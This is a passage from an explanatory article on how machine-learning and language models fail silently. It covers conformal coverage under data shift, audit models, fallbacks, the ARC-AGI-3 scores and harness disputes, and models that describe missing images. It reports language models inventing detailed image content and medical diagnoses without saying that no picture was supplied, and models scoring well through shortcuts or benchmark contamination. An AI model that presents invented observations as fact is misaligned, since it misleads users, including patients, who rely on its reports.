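For n calibration cases and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the score whose rank is (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up. Here that is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.65. For a new photograph, the set includes every label with a score of 0.65 or less, which means a probability of at least 35%. If the classifier gives "cat" 50%, "dog" 40% and "rabbit" 10%, the set is "cat or dog". If it gives "dog" 95%, the set is "dog". With a target of 95%, the rank would be 11, but there are only ten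 scores, so the set would have to include all three labels.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new photograph comes from the same population as the ten, its score is equally likely to take any of the 11 ranks. The chance that it is one of the lowest nine is 9/11, or 82%, which meets the target. The argument requires the new case to be *exchangeable* with the calibration cases, meaning that every order of the 11 cases is equally likely. Even a poor model covers the right answer 80% of the time, but with larger sets.

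The rate the procedure guarantees, called *coverage*, is an average over the whole population. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a model that has memorised 90% of the cases it will be given and fails on the rest. Its label sets can reach 90% coverage by including the right answer for every memorised case and for none of the others. The procedure also can't help with a photograph of an airplane, because no set made from the three labels includes the right answer.

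### When the new cases are not exchangeable

Lee's study shows what can happen when the guarantee's assumption fails. Lee trained models on records from before February 2020, then calibrated them to a 90% coverage target on the first half of the records from February to July 2020. The table shows average coverage over 50 training runs, on the second half of the February to July records and on records from after July.

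| Task | Possible answers | Coverage, to July 2020 | Coverage, after July 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales office | 25 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Delivery terms, whole order | 13 | 95.5% | 87.0% |
| Delivery terms, single item | 13 | 95.0% | 83.7% |
| Plant | 35 | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Shipping point | 69 | 91.2% | 72.7% |
| Shipping condition | 45 | 93.5% | 21.8% |
| Payment terms | 137 | 90.8% | 13.7% |
| Sales group | 459 | 83.6% | 12.4% |

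On the last three tasks, the sets also became smaller as coverage collapsed. A user would have seen shorter lists of likely answers and might have concluded that the predictions had become more precise. Some models failed badly while others, trained identically except for the random seed, hardly changed. For shipping points, average coverage was 72.7%, but in half of the 50 runs it was about 90% or more.

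In all three of the worst tasks, a single feature accounted for about half of the model's total feature importance. In at least two of them, that feature was the sales document number. Only about 2% of all document numbers appear in both periods, so the models had learned a shortcut that was bound to stop working. Lee proposes checking for this before use, and flagging any model in which one feature has more than 40% of the importance. Across 16 tasks from nine fields, the top feature's share of importance had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss of coverage. But Lee chose the 40% limit using the eight supply-chain tasks, and on the eight other datasets it caught only one of the two failures. The check is also specific to models built from decision trees in sequence, like XGBoost. For neural networks, the correlation was only 0.43.

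Users can repair coverage after a shift if they keep learning the right answers. *Adaptive conformal inference* enlarges the model's set of possible answers after a miss and shrinks it after a success. It raised coverage on the three worst tasks by 48 to 72 points. For sales groups, though, the sets grew to between 74% and 89% of the 459 possible answers. Sets that large reflect the model's uncertainty but are useless for choosing a sales group. Retraining every three months added 19 points on shipping conditions but only 2 on sales groups.

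### Changes that only new labels can reveal

No test of the inputs can detect pure concept shift, in which the right answers change but the inputs do not. Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated this with CALD on ten datasets by swapping the class labels and leaving the inputs unchanged. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 points. On nine of the datasets, CALD's AUROC for detecting the change stayed within 0.03 of its value with no change. On the tenth it rose from 0.57 to 0.79, but only because their sampling had slightly altered the inputs too.

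They also changed how common each class was, which alters the mix of inputs. CALD detected this change with an AUROC of at least 0.92 on seven of the ten datasets, although the change barely affected accuracy. The monitor missed the changes that ruined the model and caught many that did little harm. Both kinds of change were artificial, and real ones rarely happen in isolation. A new disease variant that alters what a symptom means will probably also alter how often doctors record it.

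A modest number of new labels can reveal a large drop in accuracy, whatever caused it. Suppose a model used to be right 95% of the time, and each month someone finds the correct answers for 100 random cases. An alarm set to go off at ten or more errors would give a false alarm in about 3% of months. If accuracy fell to 80%, it would go off in 99.8% of months. If accuracy fell only to 93%, it would go off in 16% of months, so detecting small declines takes many more labels. The labels also have to arrive soon enough for users to act on them.

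### A second model that predicts mistakes

Users can use new labels to measure accuracy and also to train an *audit model*, as Zhou and colleagues do. An audit model predicts whether the original model's answer is right, using the input, the original model's confidence and other signals, such as the input's distance from the training data. It learns from newly labelled cases, each marked by whether the original model got it right. Predicting whether an answer is right is usually easier than learning all the classes again, so training an audit model may need fewer labels than retraining the original model.

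Conformal prediction then uses the audit model's output. Suppose the original model labels a tissue image "tumour" with 99% confidence, but the audit model estimates a 60% chance that the label is correct. One version of the method replaces the original probabilities with 60% for "tumour" and 40% for "no tumour". Another keeps the original probabilities but sets the threshold according to the audit model's score. Both versions train the audit model on part of the new labelled data and calibrate on the rest, so the coverage guarantee holds for the new population.

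In one test, the researchers gave a CIFAR-10 classifier a mixture of 80% ordinary photographs and 20% photographs with severely altered contrast. They sorted the images by how often the classifier was right on similar ones. All the methods in the table reached about 90% coverage overall. The audit row shows the version that keeps the original probabilities and adjusts the threshold.

| Method | Coverage, least reliable images | Average set size | Coverage, most reliable images | Average set size |
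|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 59.1% | 4.9 | 97.4% | 2.1 |
| Retrained model | 84.5% | 7.0 | 92.0% | 7.5 |
| Original model with audit | 85.8% | 8.1 | 91.8% | 2.3 |

The original model met the overall target by covering too many easy images and too few hard ones. Retraining on the new labels fixed most of this but gave large sets of labels for every image. With the audit model, the sets were large only where the classifier was unreliable. A set containing eight of the ten labels does little to narrow down what the picture shows, but it is a clear sign that a person should look at the picture.

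An audit model has to learn from a population that has already changed. If the data shift again, its training examples and the calibration cases are both out of date, and it could fail as silently as the model it audits. Zhou and colleagues say their main limitation is the quality of the audit model, especially when there are few labels. Their tests on real images used between 200 and 2,000 labels.

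### A planned fallback

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs doesn't say what to predict for them. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, let the user decide this in advance. Their method mixes the model's prediction with a fallback prediction that the user chooses:

p(y|x) = T · p_model(y|x) + (1 − T) · p_fallback(y|x).

A small added network sets the weight T between 0 and 1 based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the input's features are. By design, T falls or stays level as the distance grows, and it eventually approaches zero. The network learns only from familiar validation data and leaves the original model unchanged.

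A user with no better fallback for a predicted number can use a bell curve with the average and standard deviation of the model's predictions on its training data. For the model that learned height from children aged 2 to 10, these might be 112 cm and 15 cm. The model predicts 203 cm for a 20-year-old. Suppose that prediction has a standard deviation of 5 cm and T is 0.25. The mixture then has an average of 135 cm and a standard deviation of 42 cm. The average is still wrong, but the large standard deviation would warn the user.

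For an even more unusual input, T approaches zero and the prediction becomes 112 cm, give or take 15 cm. This is also badly wrong for an adult, and the narrower margin makes it look more certain than the mixture did. A user who knew that the inputs might include adults could choose a fallback of 170 cm instead. Ziomek and colleagues describe the choice of fallback as the method's main limitation. In their view, any prediction far from the training data rests on some assumption, and TrustMix makes that assumption explicit.

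TrustMix improved predictions in many of the tests. The penalty for each prediction was minus the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the correct number. On corrupted photographs of faces, the median penalty fell from 8.36 to 1.57. For a CIFAR-100 classifier on severely corrupted images, the calibration error fell from 0.29 to 0.19, which is still poor. TrustMix can help more when unusual features go together with worse predictions. The rank correlation between the two was positive in all nine settings measured, but it ranged from 0.49 for faces down to 0.08 for the engine power of ships. If an unfamiliar input produces ordinary features, T stays high and the fallback is not used.

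### Local trials and human review

A hospital can test a model on its own patients before anyone relies on it. In a *silent trial*, the model runs on live data but staff don't see its output, and the hospital later compares the output with what happened to the patients. This can expose any kind of failure that affects local patients, including failures caused by a change in how inputs relate to answers. The University of Michigan made the same comparison with past records when it checked Epic's sepsis model.

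A silent trial has to include enough cases of the outcome that matters. At Michigan's rate of about 66 sepsis cases per 1,000 stays, a trial with 100 stays would include only six or seven. With 1,000 stays, the hospital could estimate the share of missed cases to within about 11 percentage points. A silent trial also can't show how staff would respond to the model's output, because they don't see it.

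A trial before use also covers only the period in which it runs, so it doesn't replace regular checks afterwards. Lee repeated the supply-chain study with models trained on records from 2018 and tested on the second half of 2019, and coverage fell by no more than 2 points on any task. A company that ran its trial then would have had no reason to reject any of the eight models.

Even skilled reviewers will miss a model's confident errors if they see only the answers with confidence below a threshold. Users can catch some of these errors by also sending reviewers a random sample of the answers that passed. Suppose a system accepts 10,000 answers a month and 2% of them are wrong. A random sample of 200 would include about four of the errors, and the chance of including none is less than 2%. The user could then estimate roughly how many errors there are, but about 196 others would remain in the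 accepted answers.

The sample is most useful if reviewers write down their own answers before seeing the model's, so that a confident wrong answer can't sway them. They also need to be able to recognise the right answer. Anyone can see that a picture labelled "dog" shows an airplane, but a chemist can't always tell by looking whether a ligand's predicted position is right.

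## How do broad language models blur the line, and how do they still fail unlike people?

A language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, and the leading ones can also interpret pictures, write programs and answer questions on almost any subject. Broad training reduces silent failure because far more inputs resemble something in the training data, and because the model can pick up a new task from its *prompt*, the text that a user gives it. In 2026, one leading model learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. But broadly trained models still fail silently. For example, in the same year, other leading models described pictures that nobody had given them.

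### Wider data and tasks in the prompt

The airplane photograph was far OOD for the cat-and-dog classifier, but it is an ordinary input for a model trained on millions of captioned pictures, many of them of airplanes. A language model can also reply "this is neither a cat nor a dog" or "there is no picture here", which the classifier couldn't do because it had only two labels. The language model still generates each word from a softmax over its vocabulary, so it returns some text for any prompt.

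Learning a task from a prompt is called *in-context learning*. Given the prompt "apple: 5, fig: 3, banana:", a model that works out that the numbers count letters will continue with 6. Given "apple: a, fig: f, banana:", it will continue with b, without any change to its weights. Training fixes the mapping p(y|x) that a narrow model computes, but a language model computes p(y|x, examples), so a user can change the mapping by changing the examples. The tabular foundation models described earlier also work this way.

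Broad language models make it harder to say whether an input is familiar. The pair "banana: 6" may never have appeared in the training text, but the model has seen the same kind of problem in countless lists where every line follows one rule. It learned to find such rules from its training, so it can fail when a prompt has an unusual structure. When it fails, it still continues the list with a number that looks reasonable.

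### Can anyone tell what is outside the training data?

Engineers who build a narrow model usually have its training set and can compare new inputs with it. Companies rarely disclose the training data for their leading language models, and there is too much of it for anyone to read. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the question "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" as a possible out-of-distribution prompt, because it may be rare in the training data and lead some models to a wrong answer. Similar riddles are common, so whether this one counts as unfamiliar depends on data that outsiders can't inspect.

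Even a complete list of a model's training data would not show whether a test is new to it, because a model can prepare for a test without seeing any of its questions. In the ARC tests, which François Chollet began in 2019, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule and must apply the rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains how a developer could ask a model to invent similar puzzles, check its solutions automatically, train it on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. A secret test would then contain little that was new to the model, even though none of its questions had been in the training data.

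The foundation believes this has happened with its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. Part of its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of numbers and didn't mention the test's name or any colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours the test uses for those numbers. The model had clearly learned about ARC data, although this doesn't show how much that knowledge raised its score.

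Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence. They may estimate from internet text how common a task is, or choose a model that came out before the test. They can also write new tests and keep them secret, as the foundation did next.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games, 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the goal and the rules. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as a drawing of a key, so that a player needs only basic ideas about objects, space, simple physics and the behaviour of other agents.

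Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. The claim that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that every game has been solved by someone on a first attempt, not that a typical person can solve them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. For each level it is

(human actions / model's actions)²,

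up to a cap slightly above human performance. The human figure is the middle result among the people who completed the level. If that is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, a model that completes the first two at human speed and then gets stuck scores 20%, or 5% if it needs twice as many actions. A low score can therefore hide some progress.

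| Model | Date (2026) | Score on the semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |

The first figure comes from the foundation's April revision. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a best score of 0.37% in March, under the scoring rule then in use. The July scores come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, and the September score comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

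### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

The 99.9% score that OpenAI highlighted in its announcement of Astra is also real, but it comes from a different *harness*, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and compress the older parts of a long session instead of dropping them.

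With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning effort setting, "none", compared with 62.7% with the Standard harness at the highest setting. Its adapter scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% across all six effort settings, and that range matters more than the 99.9% figure.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In OpenAI's own run, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% with retained reasoning and compression, compared with 7.8% in the official test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general settings open to all of a company's customers are fair, but a harness containing knowledge of the test is not.

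Both scores are useful, for different comparisons. People remember their earlier thoughts when they play, so the adapter is arguably closer to the conditions of the human tests. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Many news reports wrongly mixed the two when they set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. No higher score seems to have appeared since, and EconoTimes (2026) still reported the same two figures on 28 October.

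### General skill or wider coverage?

One reading is that the best models have gained a real ability to learn new things. The foundation kept the games private and deliberately made them unlike the public examples. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It also invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned. ARC Prize calls the result a step change but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

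The other interpretation is that training now covers this kind of puzzle and that search accounts for much of the remaining performance. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar games, though there is no proof that it did. Some evidence comes from Witness, Guanghan Ning's private set of puzzle games, where Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a game built from common mechanics before its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this fits training on data from the same genre.

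Search has worked on these games before. In 2025, the foundation released a preview with a handful of games and ran a competition on it. The top two entries explored as many moves as they could to find a winning combination, and the best scored 12.58%. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a similar program that recorded every screen it reached and tried untested moves from there. It clearly outperformed the language models of the time without having to understand the games.

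Blind search can't explain Astra's result, because it takes a great many actions and Astra used few. However, the score counts only moves in the game, so a model can search at length in its own reasoning without lowering its score. When ARC Prize gave Astra a separate workspace for running code, Astra wrote maze solvers and planners for individual games. To search this way, a model first has to work out the rules well enough to simulate the game. That was the hard part of the test, so this kind of search is evidence of skill.

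Each reading probably explains part of the rise. The scores are strong evidence that a model can now learn an unfamiliar game of this type by playing it, which is more than the local generalisation that Chollet attributes to narrow models. They are weaker evidence about other kinds of unfamiliar problem, because the games have fixed rules, a clear end and no randomness, and a player who misunderstands one finds out quickly when the level doesn't end. Most of the silent failures in the earlier sections happened without such feedback.

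### Descriptions of images that were not there

A person who is asked about an X-ray but not given one will ask where it is. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do the same. They wrote 200 questions about pictures, such as "What is the license plate number shown?", and sent them without any picture to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They called it a *mirage* when a model answered without mentioning the missing picture or expressing any doubt. All the models did this more than 60% of the time on average. After the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most of the models did it 90% to 100% of the time.

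The answers were detailed. Gemini 3 Pro gave the license plate as BYR 3342, from Texas, and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle, each with the features a textbook would list. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis from five types of medical image, 200 times each. It often answered "normal," but it more often named a disease, including heart attacks and skin cancer. If a patient's photograph failed to upload, such a model could report a melanoma without any sign that the image was missing.

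These prompts were unusually misleading in stating that one image was attached. But automated systems often add such a line, so a lost file could easily produce the same prompt. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' own chat applications until the researchers added the same line there.

Asadi and colleagues then gave four models six standard tests of visual understanding with the pictures removed. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. Part of this is due to chance. One test has only yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 75% with the pictures would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing. But the tests with four or five options were also largely answerable from the text.

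Their most striking result came from a small text-only language model with three billion adjustable numbers. They trained it further on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays, with every X-ray removed. On the held-out test, it beat all the leading models, which were given the X-rays, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote convincing explanations of what the X-rays supposedly showed.

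This is a shortcut like the star-and-moon network's. The test questions came from the same population as the training questions, so patterns in their wording were enough to score well. A high score on this test therefore can't show whether a model used the X-rays, though the result doesn't mean that leading models ignore them.

To measure vision more directly, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture. On a microscopy test, this left 240 of 1,042 questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with the pictures fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The lower score probably understates the model's visual ability. Random guessing among five options would score 20%, so the remaining questions must include many whose wording points to a wrong answer. The researchers advise against treating the new scores as absolute.

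### Why training permits mirages

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the training loss. They prove that if the question alone makes the answer predictable, the best model that ignores the image has only a slightly higher loss than the best model that uses it. The difference in loss is I(A; V | Q), the information the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known.

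Suppose the right answer to a question is "yes" for half of the images. A model that ignores the image can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 50%, for an average penalty of 0.69, while a model that reads every image perfectly has a penalty of zero. If the answer is "yes" for 90% of the images, the model that ignores them can lower its penalty to 0.33, and at 99% to 0.06. Training still favours using the image, but the advantage shrinks as "yes" becomes more common.

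The second cause also explains the classifier's confidence at x = 5. Training data pair each question with its proper image, so the loss never depends on what the model does when the image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model then answers as if it had the kind of image that usually accompanies such a question. Doctors tend to save and discuss scans that show something wrong, which would explain why the invented diagnoses are skewed towards disease.

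If this account is right, adding the missing cases to training should help, and it does. The researchers retrained ten openly available models. Each training question appeared with its own image, with a blank one, with a wrong image of the same type and with a wrong image of another type, and the correct response to the last three was to decline. On new questions with blank or wrong images, the rate of mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining mirages involved a wrong image of the right type, such as another patient's X-ray. Similarly, training classifiers on sample outliers helped least with images close to the familiar ones. But one of the retrained models, trained four times with different random seeds, also refused to answer for about 3.5% of valid images in the best case and 25% in the worst.

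### Do newer models still do it?

GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and the other models in the mirage study have since been replaced. The closest test of their successors is in *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), which used 1,116 questions to measure how often 28 models pointed out that an image was missing. On average, they did so for 9.2% of the questions. Grok 4.7 did so for 51.2%, and GPT-6 Astra for 48.0%, up from 15.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 3.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 0.8%.

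These figures aren't mirage rates, because a model that failed to mention the missing image may have answered from the text without inventing anything, or expressed doubt in another way. Claude's figures also include cases in which a safety filter blocked the answer. But even the best model failed to mention the missing image in nearly half of its answers, so at least some current models probably still have the problem.

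Current models can also misread pictures they do receive. *CueClash* (2026) tested how well they judge objects' positions in three dimensions and found that their judgements stay close to the picture's flat layout. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.7% on 600 questions when given the images, and 95.5% when given the objects' ground coordinates as text instead. Its main difficulty was apparently getting the positions from the picture, since it could usually reason about them when they were provided as text.

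### Rare answers and easy questions

An older line of research looked for traces of next-word prediction in how language models solve problems. A *shift cipher* moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so "cat" becomes "png" with a shift of 13 and "omf" with a shift of 12. A person who can undo one can undo the other. But people on internet forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while a shift of 12 is rare. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) explains that this difference lets researchers separate how common a task is from how complicated it is.

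McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages in shift ciphers in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). It decoded at least half of the messages correctly with the common shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. Accuracy also depends on how probable the answer is as a piece of text. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. The model decoded 92% of messages when the answer was very probable and 47% when it was very improbable.

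People also find probable words easier to decode, because they can guess the end of a half-decoded sentence. But a person who counts along the alphabet letter by letter doesn't need to guess. There seems to be no published repeat of either test on a 2026 model. Reasoning models have improved so much since o1 that the old accuracy figures can't be assumed to be current, and it is unknown whether any of the effect remains.

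How hard a problem is for people is also a poor guide to whether a language model will solve it. In 2024, Lexin Zhou and co-workers reported in *Nature* that models made errors on easy tasks while succeeding at hard ones. People often call this pattern "jagged" intelligence. Some of it comes from faulty tests. For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025), researchers checked leading models' errors on simple benchmarks by hand. On most of the benchmarks, wrong answer keys or badly worded questions caused most of the supposed errors. After the researchers removed these, almost every model still made mistakes on almost every benchmark, but far fewer.

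More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists in another form. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave several models problems from a graduate economics exam, with and without a red herring. Each model also rated the problems' difficulty in separate sessions. The red herring lowered accuracy most on the problems that the model had rated as easy. Some of this difference is unavoidable, since a red herring can't reduce accuracy on a problem that a model never solves. But the result also means that one irrelevant detail may be enough to make a model fail an easy problem it would otherwise solve.

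### Do people have the same blind spots?

People also miss obvious things, fall for trick questions, and get misled by red herrings. A foolish mistake by a language model is therefore not enough to show that it fails differently from a person. Showing that requires comparing people and models on the same problems.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) made such a comparison for everyday reasoning and found that people and models often gave the same wrong answers. For example, both tended to miss an item about a bowl of soup for which the right answer was "colder". Carelessness could not fully explain the human errors, because people were broadly consistent when they saw the items again. The models also agreed with one another, even on errors that looked like the quirks of a single system.

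LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, made a more detailed comparison on the original ARC puzzles by looking for the rule a solver had followed to reach each wrong answer. They started with a short program that solves the puzzle correctly, had a language model suggest small changes to it, and kept a changed program only if it produced exactly the same wrong grid as the solver. They found such a program for about half of the errors, both for people and for the two openly available models in the study, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

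The rules recovered from people and models had much in common. In one puzzle, the correct rule was to colour the least common shape red and the others blue. A frequent human error was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. Applying the right operation to the wrong feature in this way was the most common type of mistake for both people (45%) and models (43% to 64%), so people evidently take shortcuts too. Both groups also tended to follow rules simpler than the correct one.

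When a model was more accurate than people, its errors were hard to tell from theirs. The researchers trained classifiers to predict from the recovered program whether a person or a model had made an error on a puzzle. For Qwen3.5-27B, the AUROC was between 0.58 and 0.61, not reliably better than guessing. For GPT-OSS-120B at its two lower reasoning settings, where it was less accurate than people, the AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.77.

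How hard a puzzle was for people was only weakly related to how hard it was for the models. Across 400 puzzles, the rank correlation between people's success rates and a model's was 0.30 to 0.34. An earlier survey, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), described no relation at all. The model setups correlated more strongly with each other, at 0.49 to 0.82, partly because three of the four were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

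The objection is therefore half right. When a person and a capable model both fail a puzzle, they often make similar mistakes. But a model mostly fails on puzzles that a person would not expect it to fail, so a reviewer who checks only the answers to hard-looking questions will miss many of its errors. A second language model may be a poor substitute for that reviewer, since models tend to fail on the same problems. These studies tested only reasoning about information that was present. None asked people to describe a picture they had not received, though probably few people would invent details such as a license plate number.

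## Can a language model tell when it does not know?

A language model can tell to some extent when it does not know. It often contains information about whether its answer is right, and researchers can extract some of it by asking the same question twice or examining the numbers in the model's hidden layers. But the reply that a user reads may not reflect this information, partly because most tests score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. The best evidence concerns missing facts, such as the birthday of someone who isn't famous. Researchers know much less about what happens on unfamiliar kinds of tasks.

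### Three meanings of confidence

In May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, and told it to answer only if it knew. They asked three times, and the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. According to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, all three dates were wrong and his birthday is in autumn.

A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random, in proportion to the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible next words. If the model had given one date a probability of 99%, three tries would almost always have produced the same date. The dates changed, so the model had probably spread the probability over many dates. In this sense its confidence was low, as it should have been.

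The confidence a model states can differ from the probabilities it assigns to possible answers. Each reply gave only a date, with no expression of doubt. If the model had added "I'm 95% sure", it would have generated those words in the same way as the date, and the 95% would not necessarily have matched the probabilities behind the date.

The hidden layers may also hold information that affects neither the word probabilities nor the stated confidence. Researchers look for it with a *probe*, a small separate classifier that uses the model's internal numbers to predict something, such as the right answer to the question.

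The probability a language model gives a reply can differ from how likely the reply is to be true. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and replies "Paris" 60% of the time, "It's Paris" 30% of the time and "The capital is Paris" 10% of the time. All three replies are correct, but none has a probability above 60%. A false sentence can also consist mostly of probable words. After "was born on 3", the name of a month is almost certain to come next, whether or not the date is correct.

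Multiple-choice questions avoid this difficulty because the answer is a single letter. GPT-4 was well calibrated on such questions after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It was less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good responses.

### Why a model invents missing facts

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a language model can produce false statements even when it is pretrained only on true ones.

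Their simplest case involves facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose that 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. A method that goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing then estimates that about 20% of further birthday statements would concern people whose birthday doesn't appear there at all. The model has learned how often text of this kind gives a date, but not which date belongs to a new person. If it imitates the text, it will give a date anyway, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong. So a pretrained model should get at least roughly 20% of birthdays wrong.

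The exact result is that, with a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is no lower than

s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, s is the share whose fact appears only once, and m is the number of possible wrong answers. If N is one billion, s is 0.2 and m is 364, the error rate is at least 18.9% minus δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often fairly probable statements occur in the model's output with how often they occur in the training text. If the two differ, rescaling the probabilities of those statements could lower the model's loss, so pretraining pushes δ towards zero. A model can escape the bound only if δ is large, for example because it outputs "I don't know" far more often than the phrase appears in the training text.

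This means that a well-calibrated pretrained model has to make mistakes, even though calibration is usually desirable. If it doesn't know a date, it can correctly assign each day of the year a probability of 1/365 and still reply with one of them, which is almost certainly wrong.

The proof covers only pretraining. Companies then train their models further, often to reduce invented answers, and this later training can teach a model to decline to answer. A program that looked up answers in a fixed table and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent a fact. The theory explains where invented facts come from, but not why they remain after the later training.

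### Signals inside the network

Evidence suggests that some part of the network registers when a fact is missing, which gives the later training something to work with. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each answer was true. The estimates were informative. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing any answer, whether they would be able to answer a question. This ability partly carried over to new tasks, although the predicted probabilities were not well calibrated there.

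In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced part of the mechanism in one of their models. A *circuit*, a group of connected internal features, produces an "I don't know" response and is active by default, but a familiar name triggers a second signal that switches it off. Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026) explains that this is why the model answered a question about a famous basketball player and declined one about an unfamiliar name.

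The mechanism misfires when a name is familiar but the model lacks the fact requested. When asked for a paper by a well-known researcher, the model named a famous paper that he had not written. His name had switched off the "I don't know" circuit. Anthropic's researchers think at least some invented answers arise this way. They traced the circuit in a single model, so other models may work differently.

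Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, looked for a signal in a task that requires no stored facts. Each prompt listed eight nouns with an action for each, such as "lamp: carry", followed by 64 random pieces of text as a distraction. It ended with a question about the action for one of the nouns. They made new random pairs for every prompt so that a model couldn't answer from memory. They tested 16 openly available models, the largest with 14 billion adjustable numbers.

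For each model, the researchers trained a probe to read the right action from the hidden layers, then looked at the questions the model had answered wrongly. In the 14 models that made enough mistakes to measure, the probe found the right action about 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for picking one of the eight actions at random. In the better models, when the researchers changed only which noun the question asked about, the probe's answer usually changed to match, so it wasn't just picking out any action in the list. So in roughly a third of the errors, the right answer may have been present in the network without determining the output.

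To detect errors, the researchers compared the probe's answer with the model's. Their score is the probe's confidence if the two agree, and minus that confidence if they disagree. Suppose the model answers "carry". If the probe also answers "carry" with 90% confidence, the score is +0.9. If the probe answers "paint" with 90% confidence, the score is −0.9, and the model's answer is probably wrong. The probe's confidence alone can't distinguish these cases, because it is 90% in both.

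On average, this score's AUROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, measured as the gap between its two highest logits. The probe's confidence alone added only 0.003, which could be chance. The probe beat another simple score, the entropy of the model's probabilities over the possible answers, by only 0.025, with a margin of error that included zero. Much of the useful information was therefore available in the output probabilities, without a probe.

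Ravulapalli and colleagues also tested whether a probe keeps working when the data change. They trained probes for six models, then altered the prompts in several ways without retraining the probes. The table gives the probes' average improvement in AUROC over the model's own confidence.

| Prompts | Average improvement | Models that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.120 | 6 of 6 |
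| New nouns and actions | 0.110 | 6 of 6 |
| New distracting text | 0.104 | 6 of 6 |
| A different amount of distraction | 0.086 | 6 of 6 |
| New words and new distracting text | 0.074 | 5 of 6 |
| New distracting text and a different amount | 0.073 | 5 of 6 |

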